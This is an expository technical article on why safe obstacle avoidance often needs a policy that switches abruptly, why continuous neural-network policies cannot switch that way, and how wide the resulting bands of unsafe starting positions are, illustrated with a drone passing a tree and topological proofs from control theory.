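# Discontinuous safe decisions in control and perception, and the limits of smooth learned policies

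## The basic problem of abrupt safe decisions

A machine steering around an obstacle often has two safe options with a dangerous one between them. A drone flying at a tree can pass on the left or the right, but it hits the trunk if it steers between the two. As the drone's starting position shifts gradually from one side to the other, a sensible steering command switches abruptly at some point. Most neural networks that output such commands cannot switch abruptly, because a small enough change in input changes their output only slightly. Between the positions where such a network steers left and those where it steers right, there are therefore some where it steers straight ahead. The problem comes up in control engineering, robot learning and, in a somewhat different form, image recognition.

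### The drone and the tree

Suppose the drone flies at 5 m/s and the tree stands 15 m ahead, so the drone will reach it in 3 seconds. The drone's sideways position y, measured from the tree's centre line and positive to the right, can be anywhere in a corridor from −2 m to +2 m. When it reaches the tree, the drone must be more than 0.6 m from the centre line.

The *state* is the information that, together with the commands, fixes what happens next: here, y and the distance left to the tree. A *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that turns a state or a sensor reading into an action. To keep the arithmetic short, let the action be one sideways speed v, which the drone picks at the start and holds for the whole 3 seconds. It then arrives at y + 3v, and it clears the tree if

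y + 3v > 0.6 (on the right) or y + 3v < −0.6 (on the left).

From the centre line, y = 0, the drone must therefore move left or right at more than 0.2 m/s. The speeds that satisfy either condition form the *safe action set*, the actions that avoid harm from a given state. This set has two separate pieces, and the harmful speeds between them, from −0.2 to +0.2 m/s, are the *unsafe gap*. The gap moves with the starting position. From y = 1 m it runs from −0.53 to −0.13 m/s, so flying straight ahead is safe but drifting gently to the left is not.

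*Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning* (Grams, 2023) starts from nearly the same picture. A drone with a fixed step length can move to any point on a semicircle in front of it, and an obstacle splits the allowed points into two disjoint intervals. Such sets are awkward because they are not convex, so the average of two members can fall outside the set. For a drone on the centre line, sideways speeds of +0.3 and −0.3 m/s both avoid a collision, but their average, zero, does not.

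A reasonable policy passes the tree on the nearer side. It aims for a point 1 m off the centre line, and flies straight if the drone already has that much room. The command is 0.33 m/s to the right when the drone is one centimetre right of centre, and 0.33 m/s to the left when it is one centimetre left of centre. The point y = 0 is the *switching boundary*, the set of inputs at which the right action changes abruptly. Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define such a jump as a difference between the actions that the policy approaches from the two sides of the critical state.

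On a plot of action against state, the policy is a curve and the unsafe gap is a slanting strip that the curve must avoid. The control theorist Eduardo Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, draws such a plot for a system with one state variable x. The allowed actions form two regions, one that exists only for x below 2 and another that exists only for x above 1. No continuous curve stays within these regions for every x, but a curve with a single jump can.

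The drone's diagram differs in one respect, because so far nothing limits v and both regions extend across the whole corridor. A curve can therefore stay above the strip throughout if the drone always passes on the right, with v = (1 − y)/3. This policy is smooth and safe but wasteful, since a drone that starts at −2 m, where it could have flown straight on, travels 3 m sideways across the front of the tree. Zou and colleagues describe the same trade-off for a vehicle, where keeping to one side of the obstacle makes a continuous policy feasible but greatly reduces performance. If the drone's top sideways speed is 0.8 m/s, always passing on the right is no longer safe, because a drone that starts at −2 m gets no further than +0.4 m, which is too close to the tree. Drones that start on the far left must then pass on the left and those that start on the far right must pass on the right, and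 any continuous curve that joins these starts cuts through the strip. Topological arguments extend this conclusion to much more general obstacles.

Real drones run in *closed loop*, meaning that the policy acts repeatedly and each action changes the next input. In Sontag's notation, the state x then changes at the rate f(x, k(x)), where k is the policy and f describes the physics. The drone can therefore correct a poor first command, but the later it does so, the faster it must move. From the centre line, it needs a sideways speed of 0.2 m/s with 3 seconds left, 0.6 m/s with one second left and 1.2 m/s with half a second left. A continuous policy that treats left and right alike outputs zero on the centre line, so a drone that starts there stays on the line until it hits the tree. A drone that starts slightly off the line may or may not drift clear in time. The starting positions from which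 the policy fails make up its *unsafe band*, whose width depends on how steeply the command can change with position.

### Why a network's output does not jump

A function is continuous if its output changes by an arbitrarily small amount whenever its input changes by a small enough amount. A stronger property puts a number on this. A function f has *Lipschitz constant* L if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′,

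and L is the smallest number for which this holds. It is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, a bound on how steep the function is.

Ordinary network layers are Lipschitz continuous, and stacking them preserves this property. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives short proofs. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix A and adds a constant has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖A‖, the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never moves two inputs further apart, so its constant is 1. Constants multiply when one function feeds into another and add when two outputs are added. A network with one hidden layer and weight matrices E₁ and E₂ therefore has a constant of at most ‖E₁‖‖E₂‖. If the two norms are 4 and 5, the bound is 20, and moving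 the drone by 1 cm changes its commanded speed by at most 0.2 m/s.

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, add attention, which takes weighted averages over parts of the input with weights that depend on the input. Attention also preserves continuity. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for text under mild conditions, chiefly that the component functions are continuous and the numbers encoding position are bounded. Changing a small enough fraction of a prompt's tokens, other than the last one, then changes the model's output probabilities by an arbitrarily small amount.

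A continuous network can still change its output steeply, because large weights allow a large Lipschitz constant. With a constant of about 670, the output could swing from −0.33 to +0.33 m/s within a millimetre, but it would still pass through zero. Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021) showed this kind of interpolation in *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* using simple one-dimensional functions. Networks that map inputs directly to outputs took every intermediate value between the training points on either side of a jump.

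The argument stops applying once a program picks the option with the highest score. Suppose the drone's network outputs two scores, −y for "left" and y for "right", and the drone follows the command with the larger score. As y goes from −1 cm to +1 cm, both scores barely change, but the command flips. Language models have the same two stages. Their probabilities vary continuously in the sense of Pasten and colleagues, but the most probable token can change at a tie. Zou and colleagues build a driving policy on this principle. Their network outputs several candidate actions with probabilities, and the vehicle executes the most probable one. Averaging the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, would make the output continuous again, but equal weights on left and right would steer the vehicle straight ahead.

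Picking also works when the options form a continuous range. Florence and colleagues train a network to assign an "energy" to each pair of observation and action, and the robot takes the action with the lowest energy. They prove that a continuous energy function can reproduce any rule, including one that jumps or allows several answers, provided the rule's graph contains its limit points. For the drone, let the energy of each pair (y, v) be its distance to the nearest point on the graph of the desired policy. The lowest energy lies on the "pass left" branch left of centre and on the "pass right" branch right of centre, and the two branches tie at y = 0. The energy never changes faster than the point (y, v) moves, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, but the action that minimises it jumps by 0.67 m/s at y = 0.

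Some large networks are sparse mixtures of experts, in which a scoring layer selects a few subnetworks, the "experts", for each input and ignores the rest. *ReMoE* (2024) describes the selection as a cutoff at the k-th largest score, so an expert's contribution drops abruptly from its full weight to zero when its score falls below the cutoff. Replacing this moving cutoff with a fixed one at zero removes the jump, because an expert's weight then shrinks to zero before it drops out. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the inputs with exactly tied scores fill no volume, but that near them a tiny change of input can bring in different experts and produce a markedly different output. So not all current neural networks are continuous. These jumps are little help to the drone, however, because nothing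 ensures that the scores tie at the switching boundary or that the jump there is large enough to clear the unsafe gap.

Designers mostly regard jumps as a defect. Tran Huu and colleagues propose a way to smooth them out and report better results on language and vision tasks. *ODE Policy* (2026), which presents a robot policy whose actions follow a differential equation, notes that reinforcement learning in robotics commonly penalises changes of action from one control step to the next, because such jumps load the motors and widen the gap between simulation and reality. That concern is about jumps in time, whereas the drone needs a jump across inputs. A drone that commits to the right at the start can fly a steady course, even though a drone starting 2 cm further left would have gone the other way. Both kinds of jump can coexist with smooth motion in one system. In the simulated manipulation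 tasks of *ODE Policy*, a separate classifier decides whether to open or close the gripper, and the smooth model moves the arm. On eight tasks with much physical contact, this policy succeeded 96.2% of the time early in training, against 78.8% for the comparison policy.

### Three situations that look alike

At y = 0 three different difficulties meet, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

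One is that the best action is unique on either side of the boundary and jumps across it. At −0.3 m the shortest way round is on the left, and at +0.3 m it is on the right. *Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts* (2018) gives an early example from learned control, in which a quadcopter's best path flips from above an obstacle to below it as the starting point moves vertically. Near the flip, a single network predicted a path that violated the obstacle constraint. Adding neurons does not remove the error. The drone's ideal command jumps by 0.67 m/s, so any continuous function misses it by at least half of that, 0.33 m/s, at or arbitrarily close to the boundary. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk--Reward Optimization* (2026) therefore does not require a uniformly small error for optimal rules that jump, only that the controlled system have zero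 probability of landing exactly on a jump when a decision is due. That condition is sensible for average performance but weak for safety, since a continuous policy can also fail at inputs close to the jump.

A second difficulty arises when several actions are equally good for the same input. Two pilots who start on the centre line may go opposite ways, and neither is wrong. The target then has more than one value for the same input, a case that Florence and colleagues examine separately from jumps. This does not by itself require a jump, because if both sides were equally good from every starting position, a policy could always go right without doing any worse. The danger is that a network fitted to both pilots by least squares outputs the mean of their commands.

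The input may also be too noisy to show which side the drone is on. Suppose the sensor reads −5 cm with errors of up to 10 cm, and the true position is +5 cm. The policy sends the drone left at about 0.32 m/s, and it arrives safely 0.9 m to the left of the centre line. A single wrong reading does no harm here because both sides are open. Noise can do harm if a wall blocks one side, or if the readings keep changing sign and the drone turns back each time. Sontag treats robustness to measurement errors separately from the question of whether the feedback rule must jump.

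These problems need different remedies. A perfect position sensor does not let a continuous network jump. If a policy can jump, a bad reading will still make it jump the wrong way. Tossing a coin is harmless on the centre line but a poor rule at +2 m.

Such choices don't arise only from obstacles in space. A car that meets another vehicle coming from the side must pass ahead of it or yield. In simulations by Zou and colleagues, the safe policy switches abruptly from accelerating to braking as the car's starting point moves back. An image classifier that must choose one category can also switch abruptly. Its scores can change gradually with the image, but its chosen category changes all at once where the top two scores tie.

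## Why obstacles rule out continuous policies

A drone limited to 0.8 m/s sideways must pass the tree on the left if it starts at −2 m and on the right if it starts at +2 m, even if it corrects its course on the way. Let Y(y) be the drone's sideways position when it reaches the tree after starting at y. A safe policy makes Y(−2) less than −0.6 and Y(2) greater than 0.6. If Y is continuous, it takes every value in between, so from some starting position the drone hits the middle of the trunk, where Y = 0.

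This argument assumes that the arrival position varies continuously with the starting position, even though the policy acts many times on the way. It also depends on the speed limit and on a single direction of approach. If the machine can start anywhere around the obstacle, a topological argument, which uses only properties that survive continuous deformation, works without the speed limit or the single direction of approach.

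### A ring of robots around a pillar

Suppose the physics f and the policy π have finite Lipschitz constants L_f and L_π. In closed loop the state changes at the rate g(x) = f(x, π(x)), and Zou and colleagues bound how much this rate can differ between two states:

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L_f (‖x − x′‖ + ‖π(x) − π(x′)‖) ≤ L_f (1 + L_π) ‖x − x′‖.

So g is also Lipschitz. The Picard–Lindelöf theorem then gives exactly one trajectory from each start x. The state F(x, t) that it reaches after time t varies continuously with both x and t. The same holds for a policy that also depends on time, as long as it is Lipschitz in the state.

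Suppose a hall has a pillar in the middle and a charging dock by the east wall. Robots that can pass through one another stand in an unbroken ring around the pillar. They all follow the same continuous policy, which should bring each of them to the dock by time T without touching the pillar. Because the policy is continuous, no gap opens in the ring as the robots move, so it remains a closed curve. The number of times this curve winds around the pillar's centre is a whole number, and it can change only if the curve passes through the centre. It starts at 1. At time T the entire curve lies in the dock, to one side of the pillar, so the number is 0. Some robot must therefore have gone through the pillar.

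A fixed rule such as "keep the pillar on your left" only moves the jump from the far side of the pillar to the near side. The rule sends every robot anticlockwise, so a robot just south of the line from the pillar to the dock has a short trip, but one just north of that line must travel almost all the way around the pillar.

### What Zou and colleagues prove

The ring argument is essentially the proof that Zou and colleagues give for a general control problem. A system begins in any of a set of starting states, must satisfy its safety constraints at every moment up to a time T, and must be in a goal set at time T. They call a set *contractible* if every closed loop in it can shrink continuously to a point without leaving the allowed states. (Topologists normally use a stronger condition, that the whole set can shrink to a point, and the difference matters in three dimensions.) Their *reachable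 tuple* is the set of all state-time pairs that the system passes through between time 0 and T, from any starting state.

Their lemma says that the reachable tuple is contractible if five conditions hold:

1. The policy is Lipschitz continuous.
2. The physics is Lipschitz continuous in the state and the action.
3. Every trajectory from the starting set satisfies the constraints from time 0 to T.
4. Every such trajectory is in the goal set at time T.
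5. The goal set is contractible.

The proof starts with any loop in the reachable tuple. Its points may belong to different times, so each point follows the policy until time T and is then held there. By conditions 1 and 2, this deforms the loop continuously. The loop stays within the allowed states by condition 3 and ends in the goal set by condition 4, where it can shrink to a point by condition 5.

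The infeasibility theorem adds a sixth condition, that the starting set is not contractible. Such a set contains a loop, like the ring of robots, that cannot shrink without crossing a forbidden region. The starting states at time 0 belong to the reachable tuple, so the tuple would contain such a loop too. This contradicts the lemma, so the six conditions cannot all hold. Therefore, if the physics is Lipschitz and the goal set is contractible but the starting set is not, every Lipschitz policy breaks a constraint or misses the goal from at least one starting state.

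The other theorem concerns optimality. Suppose a planner computes the best trajectory separately for each start, without having to express the results as a single policy. If these trajectories together form a reachable tuple that is not contractible, no continuous policy can reproduce them. This theorem relies on the lemma, so it also assumes Lipschitz physics, safe arrival by time T and a contractible goal set. In the drone example, a loop can follow the best path from a start on the left, cross the goal region behind the tree, return along the best path from a start on the right, and close along the starting line. This loop encloses the tree, so any policy that reproduces the best trajectories must be discontinuous.

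### Starting on one side, or all around

Zou and colleagues claim more in their abstract than their theorems prove. They write that a feasible policy must change abruptly wherever the obstacle-free space is not simply connected, meaning that some loop in it cannot shrink to a point. A road with one obstacle in the middle fits that description. But if every vehicle approaches from the same end, the starting set is a plain strip of road in which every loop can shrink, and the theorem on infeasibility does not apply. Always passing on the right is then a safe continuous policy, and Zou and colleagues prove only that it cannot match the best trajectories. The road scenes they use to illustrate and test their method are of this kind.

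In *Buridan's Principle* (1984), a paper on decisions that depend on continuous quantities, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport considers the rule of always going right and rejects it as impractical, because no driver will pass to the right of a tree at the right-hand edge of the road.

The speed-limited drone cannot follow the rule from the far left. It starts on a line segment, so the sixth condition fails and the theorem on infeasibility does not apply, but the lemma still shows that no continuous policy is safe for it. Every safe policy must use both sides of the tree, so its reachable tuple contains a loop around the tree, which the lemma rules out for a continuous safe policy. Starting states that encircle the obstacle are therefore sufficient for infeasibility, and they are also necessary for the argument unless the machine's movement is limited, as the drone's is.

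### Earlier versions of the argument

In Lamport's earlier paper, a driver who keeps up his speed towards a tree in the road will hit it from some initial conditions, because his later position is a continuous function of his earlier one. This argument contradicts Zou and colleagues' claim to be the first to identify the mechanism that forces a policy to jump.

In 1999, Sontag illustrated the problem with a dog trying to reach a stationary cat on the other side of a rectangular obstacle. At some position, the dog must make a discontinuous decision to go left or right. Sontag calls this "fairly obvious" and derives it from a theorem of John Milnor. The theorem says that if a continuous rule makes a point *asymptotically stable*, so that trajectories starting close to it stay close and converge to it, then the set of all starting points that converge to it must be diffeomorphic to Euclidean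 space. In the dog's case, this means the set can be stretched smoothly onto the whole plane without tearing or gluing. A plane with a rectangle missing cannot be stretched this way, so under such a rule the dog cannot reach the cat from every starting point outside the obstacle. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) refers in passing to this obstruction as "well known".

Zou and colleagues' result differs from Milnor's theorem because it replaces the requirement that the goal be stable with a requirement to arrive by time T. They also treat optimality separately and put the argument in terms that people who train policies by reinforcement learning can use. Their claim to be first may be fair within that field, but the mechanism was already decades old.

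A limit on how a machine can move can also act as an obstacle. Sontag gives the example of a shopping cart that can roll forwards or backwards and turn, but cannot slide sideways. To reach a spot directly beside it, the cart must first turn one way or the other. In 1983 the control theorist Roger Brockett showed that if a continuous policy stabilises a point, the velocities that the machine can produce near that point must include every sufficiently small velocity. The cart fails this condition. When it faces along the first axis, a purely sideways velocity (0, ε), with ε nonzero, would need u cos θ = 0 and u sin θ = ε, where u is the drive command and θ the heading. For headings near zero, the first equation forces u = 0, which contradicts the second. A policy that varies with time can often overcome such obstructions, and Sontag cites a general result by Jean-Michel Coron for systems that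 stay put when they receive no command. However, such a policy does not get the ring of robots past the pillar, because their positions still vary continuously with their starting positions.

*Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilization and Safety* (Kvalheim and Koditschek, 2021) extends Brockett's condition from reaching a point to staying within a safe region S. The test uses the *Euler characteristic*, a whole number that depends only on a region's shape. If the region is divided into points, edges, faces and so on, its Euler characteristic is the number of even-dimensional pieces minus the number of odd-dimensional ones. A disc has the value 1, and each hole in it lowers the value by 1. The test applies when S is bounded and its Euler characteristic is not zero. If a continuous policy, with one trajectory from each start, immediately moves every state in S or on its edge into the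 interior, then every sufficiently weak continuous velocity field must match, somewhere in S, a velocity that the machine can produce there. Such a policy is therefore impossible if there are arbitrarily weak continuous velocity fields that the machine can match nowhere in S.

The paper applies this result to a robot that moves like the shopping cart and films an experiment. The robot must keep its camera within 90 degrees of the experiment, stay between a minimum and a maximum distance from it, and avoid n obstacles. The safe region, which includes the robot's heading, has Euler characteristic −n. The robot cannot match a velocity field that points sideways to its heading, however weak the field is. So with even one obstacle, no continuous policy meets all these requirements.

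The same test does not rule out a continuous policy for a robot that can move in any direction. Such a robot can avoid obstacles with a continuous rule that backs away from anything close and otherwise stands still. No continuous rule worked for the ring of robots because all of them also had to reach the dock. The test also rules nothing out when the Euler characteristic is zero, as it is for a flat ring. *Obstructions to Asymptotic Stabilization* (Kvalheim, 2022) shows that if two smooth velocity fields both make the same bounded closed set attracting, then close to the set one can be deformed into the other without vanishing on the way. This rules out some candidate policies even where the Euler characteristic is zero.

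### Obstacles in three dimensions

Any loop in the space around a ball can shrink to a point without touching the ball, just as a rubber band around a football can slide off over the top. When contractibility is defined by loops, the sixth condition of Zou and colleagues therefore never holds for a drone that can fly over, under and around a balloon. It can still hold when the obstacle is a pillar that runs from floor to ceiling.

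For the balloon, the argument needs a closed surface instead of a loop. If drones start at every point of a sphere around the balloon and all fly to the same landing pad, the sphere they form can't shrink to the pad without sweeping across the balloon. Belabbas and Ko (2024) prove more generally, in *Dynamic Global Feedback Stabilization*, that a feedback rule can stabilise a point from every start only if the state space is contractible in the usual sense. They name the sphere as the simplest non-contractible space in which every loop can shrink to a point. Their theorem also covers controllers with an internal state that evolves smoothly along with the machine, so adding this kind of memory doesn't remove the limit.

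An aircraft that approaches the balloon from one side needs a separate argument, which Lamport supplies. The pilot can pass on the left or right, above, below or anywhere in between, so there is no longer a choice between two options. Lamport shows that some starts nevertheless lead to a collision. Let the aircraft fly north from a vertical plane P towards a vertical plane Q that contains the balloon. He makes two assumptions:

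- From every start in P, the aircraft crosses Q.
- If it starts far enough east, west, above or below, it passes the balloon on that same side.

Let F(x) be the point where an aircraft that starts at x crosses Q, and assume that F is continuous. Draw a rectangle in P large enough for the second assumption to apply on all four sides. F maps the eastern side to points east of the balloon, the upper side to points above it, and likewise for the other two sides. The image of the rectangle is therefore a closed curve in Q around the balloon. As the rectangle shrinks to a point, its image also shrinks to a point and must cross the balloon on the way, so at least one starting point inside the rectangle leads to a collision.

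The argument depends mainly on the first assumption. Because the aircraft can't stop, circle or turn back, only the point where it crosses Q matters, and a curve in a plane can encircle the balloon after all. The second assumption excludes the policy of always climbing over the balloon, which is continuous and safe but sends even low-flying aircraft over the top.

A continuous policy can look sensible and still cause a collision. Suppose an autopilot pushes the aircraft directly away from the balloon's centre, so that an aircraft on course to cross Q at r metres from the centre crosses at r + 20r/(r + 1) metres. An aircraft with r = 5 crosses at 21.7 m, well clear of a balloon with a radius of 10 m. But the push has no defined direction at r = 0, so it must shrink to zero as r approaches 0 for the policy to be continuous. As a result, every aircraft on course to pass within about 0.84 m of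 the centre hits the balloon.

The third dimension makes the switching boundary thinner. Kvalheim and Koditschek note that when the shapes of the state space and the target do not match, a policy must leave out some set of states, a "cut", even if it works from all the others. Around a pillar in a flat hall, the cut can be a line from the pillar to the wall, which separates robots that go left from those that go right. Around a balloon in open space, a line behind the balloon is also enough, but it does not divide the space in two. Two drones with the line between them can still have similar commands if they are far enough from it, and the command can change without a jump along a path around the line from one drone to the other.

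### When a continuous choice exists

If the safe actions at each state form a single convex set, a continuous policy often exists, because a blend of two safe actions is then safe. The precise statement is a theorem of the mathematician Ernest Michael, which *Convex Structures and Continuous Selections* restates. Let each input x have a set of permitted outputs φ(x). In the setting of control, where inputs and outputs are lists of real numbers, there is a continuous function f with f(x) in φ(x) for every x if

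- each set φ(x) is non-empty, closed and convex, and
- φ is *lower semicontinuous*, which means that for every open set U of outputs, the inputs x for which φ(x) contains a point of U form an open set.

Lower semicontinuity requires that if an action is safe at one state, every sufficiently close state has a safe action close to it. Convexity alone does not guarantee a continuous policy. If a robot must drive left at 0.5 to 1 m/s in one room and right at 0.5 to 1 m/s in the next, its permitted velocities in each room form an interval, which is convex, but no continuous policy can switch from one interval to the other at the doorway.

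We can see why the theorem holds from a simplified construction. We pick a safe action at each of many closely spaced states. At the states between them, we take a weighted average of the neighbouring picks, with weights that rise and fall gradually as the state changes. The average varies continuously, and it stays safe because the set of safe actions at each state is convex.

The drone's safe set is not convex, but we can still use the theorem if we discard the left-hand option. Suppose the drone must pass at least 0.7 m to the right of centre, slightly more than the necessary 0.6 m. The permitted speeds are then v ≥ (0.7 − y)/3. This set is closed and convex and changes continuously with y, so a continuous policy exists. With a top speed of 0.8 m/s, however, the set is empty when the drone starts to the left of −1.7 m, so the theorem no longer applies to the whole corridor, which agrees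 with the earlier result.

*A Unified Theorem on Continuous Selections* (Michael and Pixley, 1980) proves that a continuous selection is still guaranteed if the sets fail to be convex only on a zero-dimensional set of inputs, such as finitely many points. This exception does not cover the drone, whose safe set has two pieces at every position in the corridor.

Engineers can also obtain convex sets by stating the safety condition with a *control barrier function*, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge. The condition limits how fast the controller may let h fall. If the machine's velocity is a linear function of the command plus a fixed term, the commands that satisfy this condition lie on one side of a flat boundary and so form a convex set. *Characterizing Safety* (2019) applies Michael's theorem to such sets to obtain a continuous controller.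 However, *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that a barrier function that satisfies only the non-strict version of the condition may admit no continuous controller.

None of this contradicts the ring of robots example, because a barrier condition only keeps a robot from hitting the pillar. The robot can still stop in front of it and never reach the dock.

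### Do the failures have measure zero?

A common reply to these theorems is that the bad starts may have *measure zero*, just as a line in a plane has no area, so a robot that starts at random would have no chance of starting at one. This is often true for robots that can stop.

The standard example is a *navigation function*, which *Optimal Navigation Functions for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2014) defines as a smooth function on the free positions with values between 0 and 1. The robot always moves downhill on this function, and the goal is the only local minimum, so the robot cannot get stuck in another. The function does have *saddle points*, which are level like the top of a mountain pass, with downward slopes in some directions and upward slopes in others. Saddles are unavoidable by the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, on which Kvalheim and Koditschek also rely. Suppose the policy moves the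 robot away from every wall and obstacle in a flat, walled room with n obstacles. If each stationary point that attracts or repels from all sides counts as +1 and each saddle as −1, the total must equal the room's Euler characteristic, 1 − n. The goal contributes +1, so there must be at least n saddles.

*Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) gives the coordinates for a case with one obstacle. The goal is at (0, 0), a round obstacle of radius 1 is centred on (4, 0), and the saddle is at about (5.69, 0), just behind the obstacle as seen from the goal. By symmetry, a robot that starts on the line behind the obstacle stays on that line and comes to rest at the saddle. A robot slightly off the line drifts away from it and eventually goes around the obstacle. Much the same holds in more general settings. The controller in *Real-Time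 Sensor-Based Feedback Control for Obstacle Avoidance in Unknown Environments* (2024) avoids sufficiently rounded obstacles in any number of dimensions and reaches the goal from almost every start. *Navigation Functions for Convex Potentials in a Space with Convex Obstacles* (2016) proves a similar result for a robot that discovers the obstacles as it goes.

Even for robots that can stop, the bad starts do not always have measure zero. *Hybrid Feedback Control for Global and Optimal Safe Navigation* (2024) reports that an earlier continuous controller, which produces nearly shortest paths, may get stuck from a set of starts with positive measure unless the obstacles meet certain restrictions. Disturbances can also create traps. According to *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback*, for any continuous rule in such a space, there are arbitrarily small disturbances of the robot's motion that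 make a set of starts away from the goal a stable trap. Deadlines matter too, because a robot that starts very close to the line behind the obstacle gets away only after a long delay. If it must arrive by a fixed time T, the starts from which it is late form a band of positive width.

The reply is wrong for a vehicle that cannot stop. The drone's arrival position Y(y) is continuous and equals zero for some start. The trunk and its safety margin extend 0.6 m to either side of zero, so any start that leads to a position between −0.6 and +0.6 m is a failure. Because Y is continuous, a small enough change from the start that leads to zero moves the arrival position by less than 0.6 m. Every start in some interval of positive length around that one therefore fails too. Lamport likewise concludes that, because the balloon has a finite size, a whole region of starting positions leads to a collision.

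Random disturbances do not remove this band, since a gust of wind that pushes one drone clear of the trunk can push another into it. A drone that starts at random has a positive, though possibly very small, probability of failing. In the simulations of Zou and colleagues, the starting points that led to failure lay within a centimetre of the centre line. They give this as the reason earlier studies, which used a limited number of random starts, had missed these failures.

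## How a smooth network crosses the switching boundary

A continuous policy that passes the tree on both sides fails from a band of starting positions, and its steepness sets a minimum width for that band. Suppose the policy chooses, once and for all at the start, an aim point a(y), the sideways position at which the drone will pass the tree. Aim points between −0.6 and +0.6 m lead to a collision, so the unsafe gap is g = 1.2 m wide. Moving along the corridor from left to right, let y₂ be the first start whose aim point reaches +0.6 m, and let y₁ be the last start before it whose aim point is −0.6 m. Every start between the two fails. If the policy has Lipschitz constant L, then

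1.2 = a(y₂) − a(y₁) ≤ L (y₂ − y₁),

so the band is at least 1.2/L metres wide, or g/L for any gap g. With L = 100 this is 1.2 cm, or 0.3% of the 4 m corridor. The true band may be wider, because L is the largest slope anywhere in the corridor and the policy may be less steep where it crosses the gap.

The same reasoning applies if the policy outputs a sideways speed v that the drone holds for 3 seconds. The drone arrives at y + 3v, so if the speed command has Lipschitz constant L, the arrival position has Lipschitz constant at most 1 + 3L. Even the very steep network with a constant of 670 per second leaves a band at least 0.6 mm wide.

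### Correcting the course in flight

A drone that keeps adjusting its sideways speed can escape from much closer to the centre line than one that sets its speed once. Suppose that near the centre line its sideways velocity is k times its current position y. If it starts at y₀, it is at y₀e^(kt) after t seconds. It hits the tree if it is still within 0.6 m of the centre after 3 seconds, so the starting positions that lead to a collision form a band extending 0.6e^(−3k) m to either side of the centre. For k = 2 per second the whole band is about 3 mm wide, or 0.07% of the corridor. For k = 1 it is about 6 cm, or 1.5%. If the drone instead computed its speed once with k = 2 and held it, it would arrive at 7y₀, and the band would be 17 cm wide.

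No other policy with the same steepness has a narrower band than the simple rule. If the commanded speed has Lipschitz constant k with respect to position, the distance between two drones grows at a rate of at most k times that distance, so in 3 seconds it grows by a factor of at most e^(3k). Two drones that arrive at −0.6 and +0.6 m must therefore have started at least 1.2e^(−3k) m apart, which is exactly the width of the simple rule's band. A speed limit widens the band slightly. With k = 2 and a top sideways speed of 0.8 m/s, it grows from 3.0 to 3.3 mm, because the drone reaches its top speed 0.4 m from the centre and can't accelerate further.

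Time matters as much as steepness, since only their product appears in the exponent. If the camera detects the tree one second before impact instead of three, the band for k = 2 is 16 cm wide. If the drone flies at 10 m/s and first detects the tree 15 m away, it has 1.5 seconds and the band is 6 cm wide, the same as for k = 1 with 3 seconds.

These percentages are collision probabilities only if drones' starting positions are spread evenly across the corridor. A drone following a planned route that runs through the tree will usually start close to the centre line. If its starting position is normally distributed around that line with a standard deviation of 10 cm, 1.2% of flights start in the 3 mm band and 23% in the 6 cm band.

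### Average error and worst-case error

Universal approximation theorems state that large enough neural networks can approximate very general functions, which seems to promise that a bigger network would solve the problem. The promise depends on how one measures the error. If the target function is continuous on a closed and bounded set of inputs, a large enough network can come as close as desired at every input. For targets that jump, *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk--Reward Optimization* uses a weaker version. Let X be a random input and f the target. There is then a sequence of ever larger networks F₁, F₂, … such that, for every ε > 0,

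P(‖Fₙ(X) − f(X)‖ > ε) → 0 as n → ∞.

Large errors become rare, but they need not become small.

The drone's ideal aim point is −1 m just left of the centre line and +1 m just right of it. If a straight ramp of slope L replaces this jump, rising from −1 to +1 m between y = −1/L and y = 1/L, and the policy is unchanged elsewhere, the mean absolute error over the corridor is 1/(4L) metres.

| Slope L of the ramp | Average error | Worst error | Unsafe band |
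|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 cm | 1 m | 12 cm |
| 100 | 2.5 mm | 1 m | 1.2 cm |
| 1,000 | 0.25 mm | 1 m | 1.2 mm |

The average error falls in proportion to the ramp's width, but the worst error stays at 1 m. A network can therefore have a tiny average error on test data and still steer a drone on the centre line into the trunk.

Many problems are judged by average performance, and for these, networks can reach the optimum despite the jumps. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk--Reward Optimization*, published in March 2026, proves this for a system that makes decisions at fixed times, with random influences in between, and has zero probability of landing exactly on a jump. As the networks and the training sample grow, the value that training achieves converges in probability to the true optimal value.

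The proof removes a small open set around the jumps, chosen so that the optimally controlled system is in it with probability less than 1/j. Outside this set the optimal rule is continuous, so networks can approximate it uniformly there. The learned policy leads to slightly different states from the optimal one, but these states converge to the optimal ones decision by decision, so they also rarely fall into the removed set. Letting j grow completes the argument.

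The drone satisfies the zero-probability condition if its starting position has a continuous distribution, because the probability of starting exactly at y = 0 is then zero. Other systems violate the condition, such as a car that must stop at a mark as quickly as possible by accelerating fully and then braking fully. The car's switching boundary consists of the combinations of distance and speed from which full braking stops it exactly at the mark. Once the car starts to brake, it stays on that boundary until it stops.

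The paper's numerical example shows why smoothing a jump is often harmless. A 65-year-old retiree with 1 million dollars chooses each year how much to withdraw, between 35,000 and 60,000 dollars, and how to invest the rest. The computed optimal withdrawal is nearly always one of the two limits and switches between them at a level of wealth that depends on the year. Of 100 training runs using networks with one hidden layer of two nodes, 64 missed the reference value by more than 1%. With two hidden layers of five nodes each, only 2 did. The learned rule smoothed the switch over a thin band of wealth levels. A retiree in that band withdraws an intermediate amount, such as 47,000 dollars, which the rules allow and which is nearly as good as the optimal one. Smoothing is dangerous for the drone because an intermediate command steers it into the tree.

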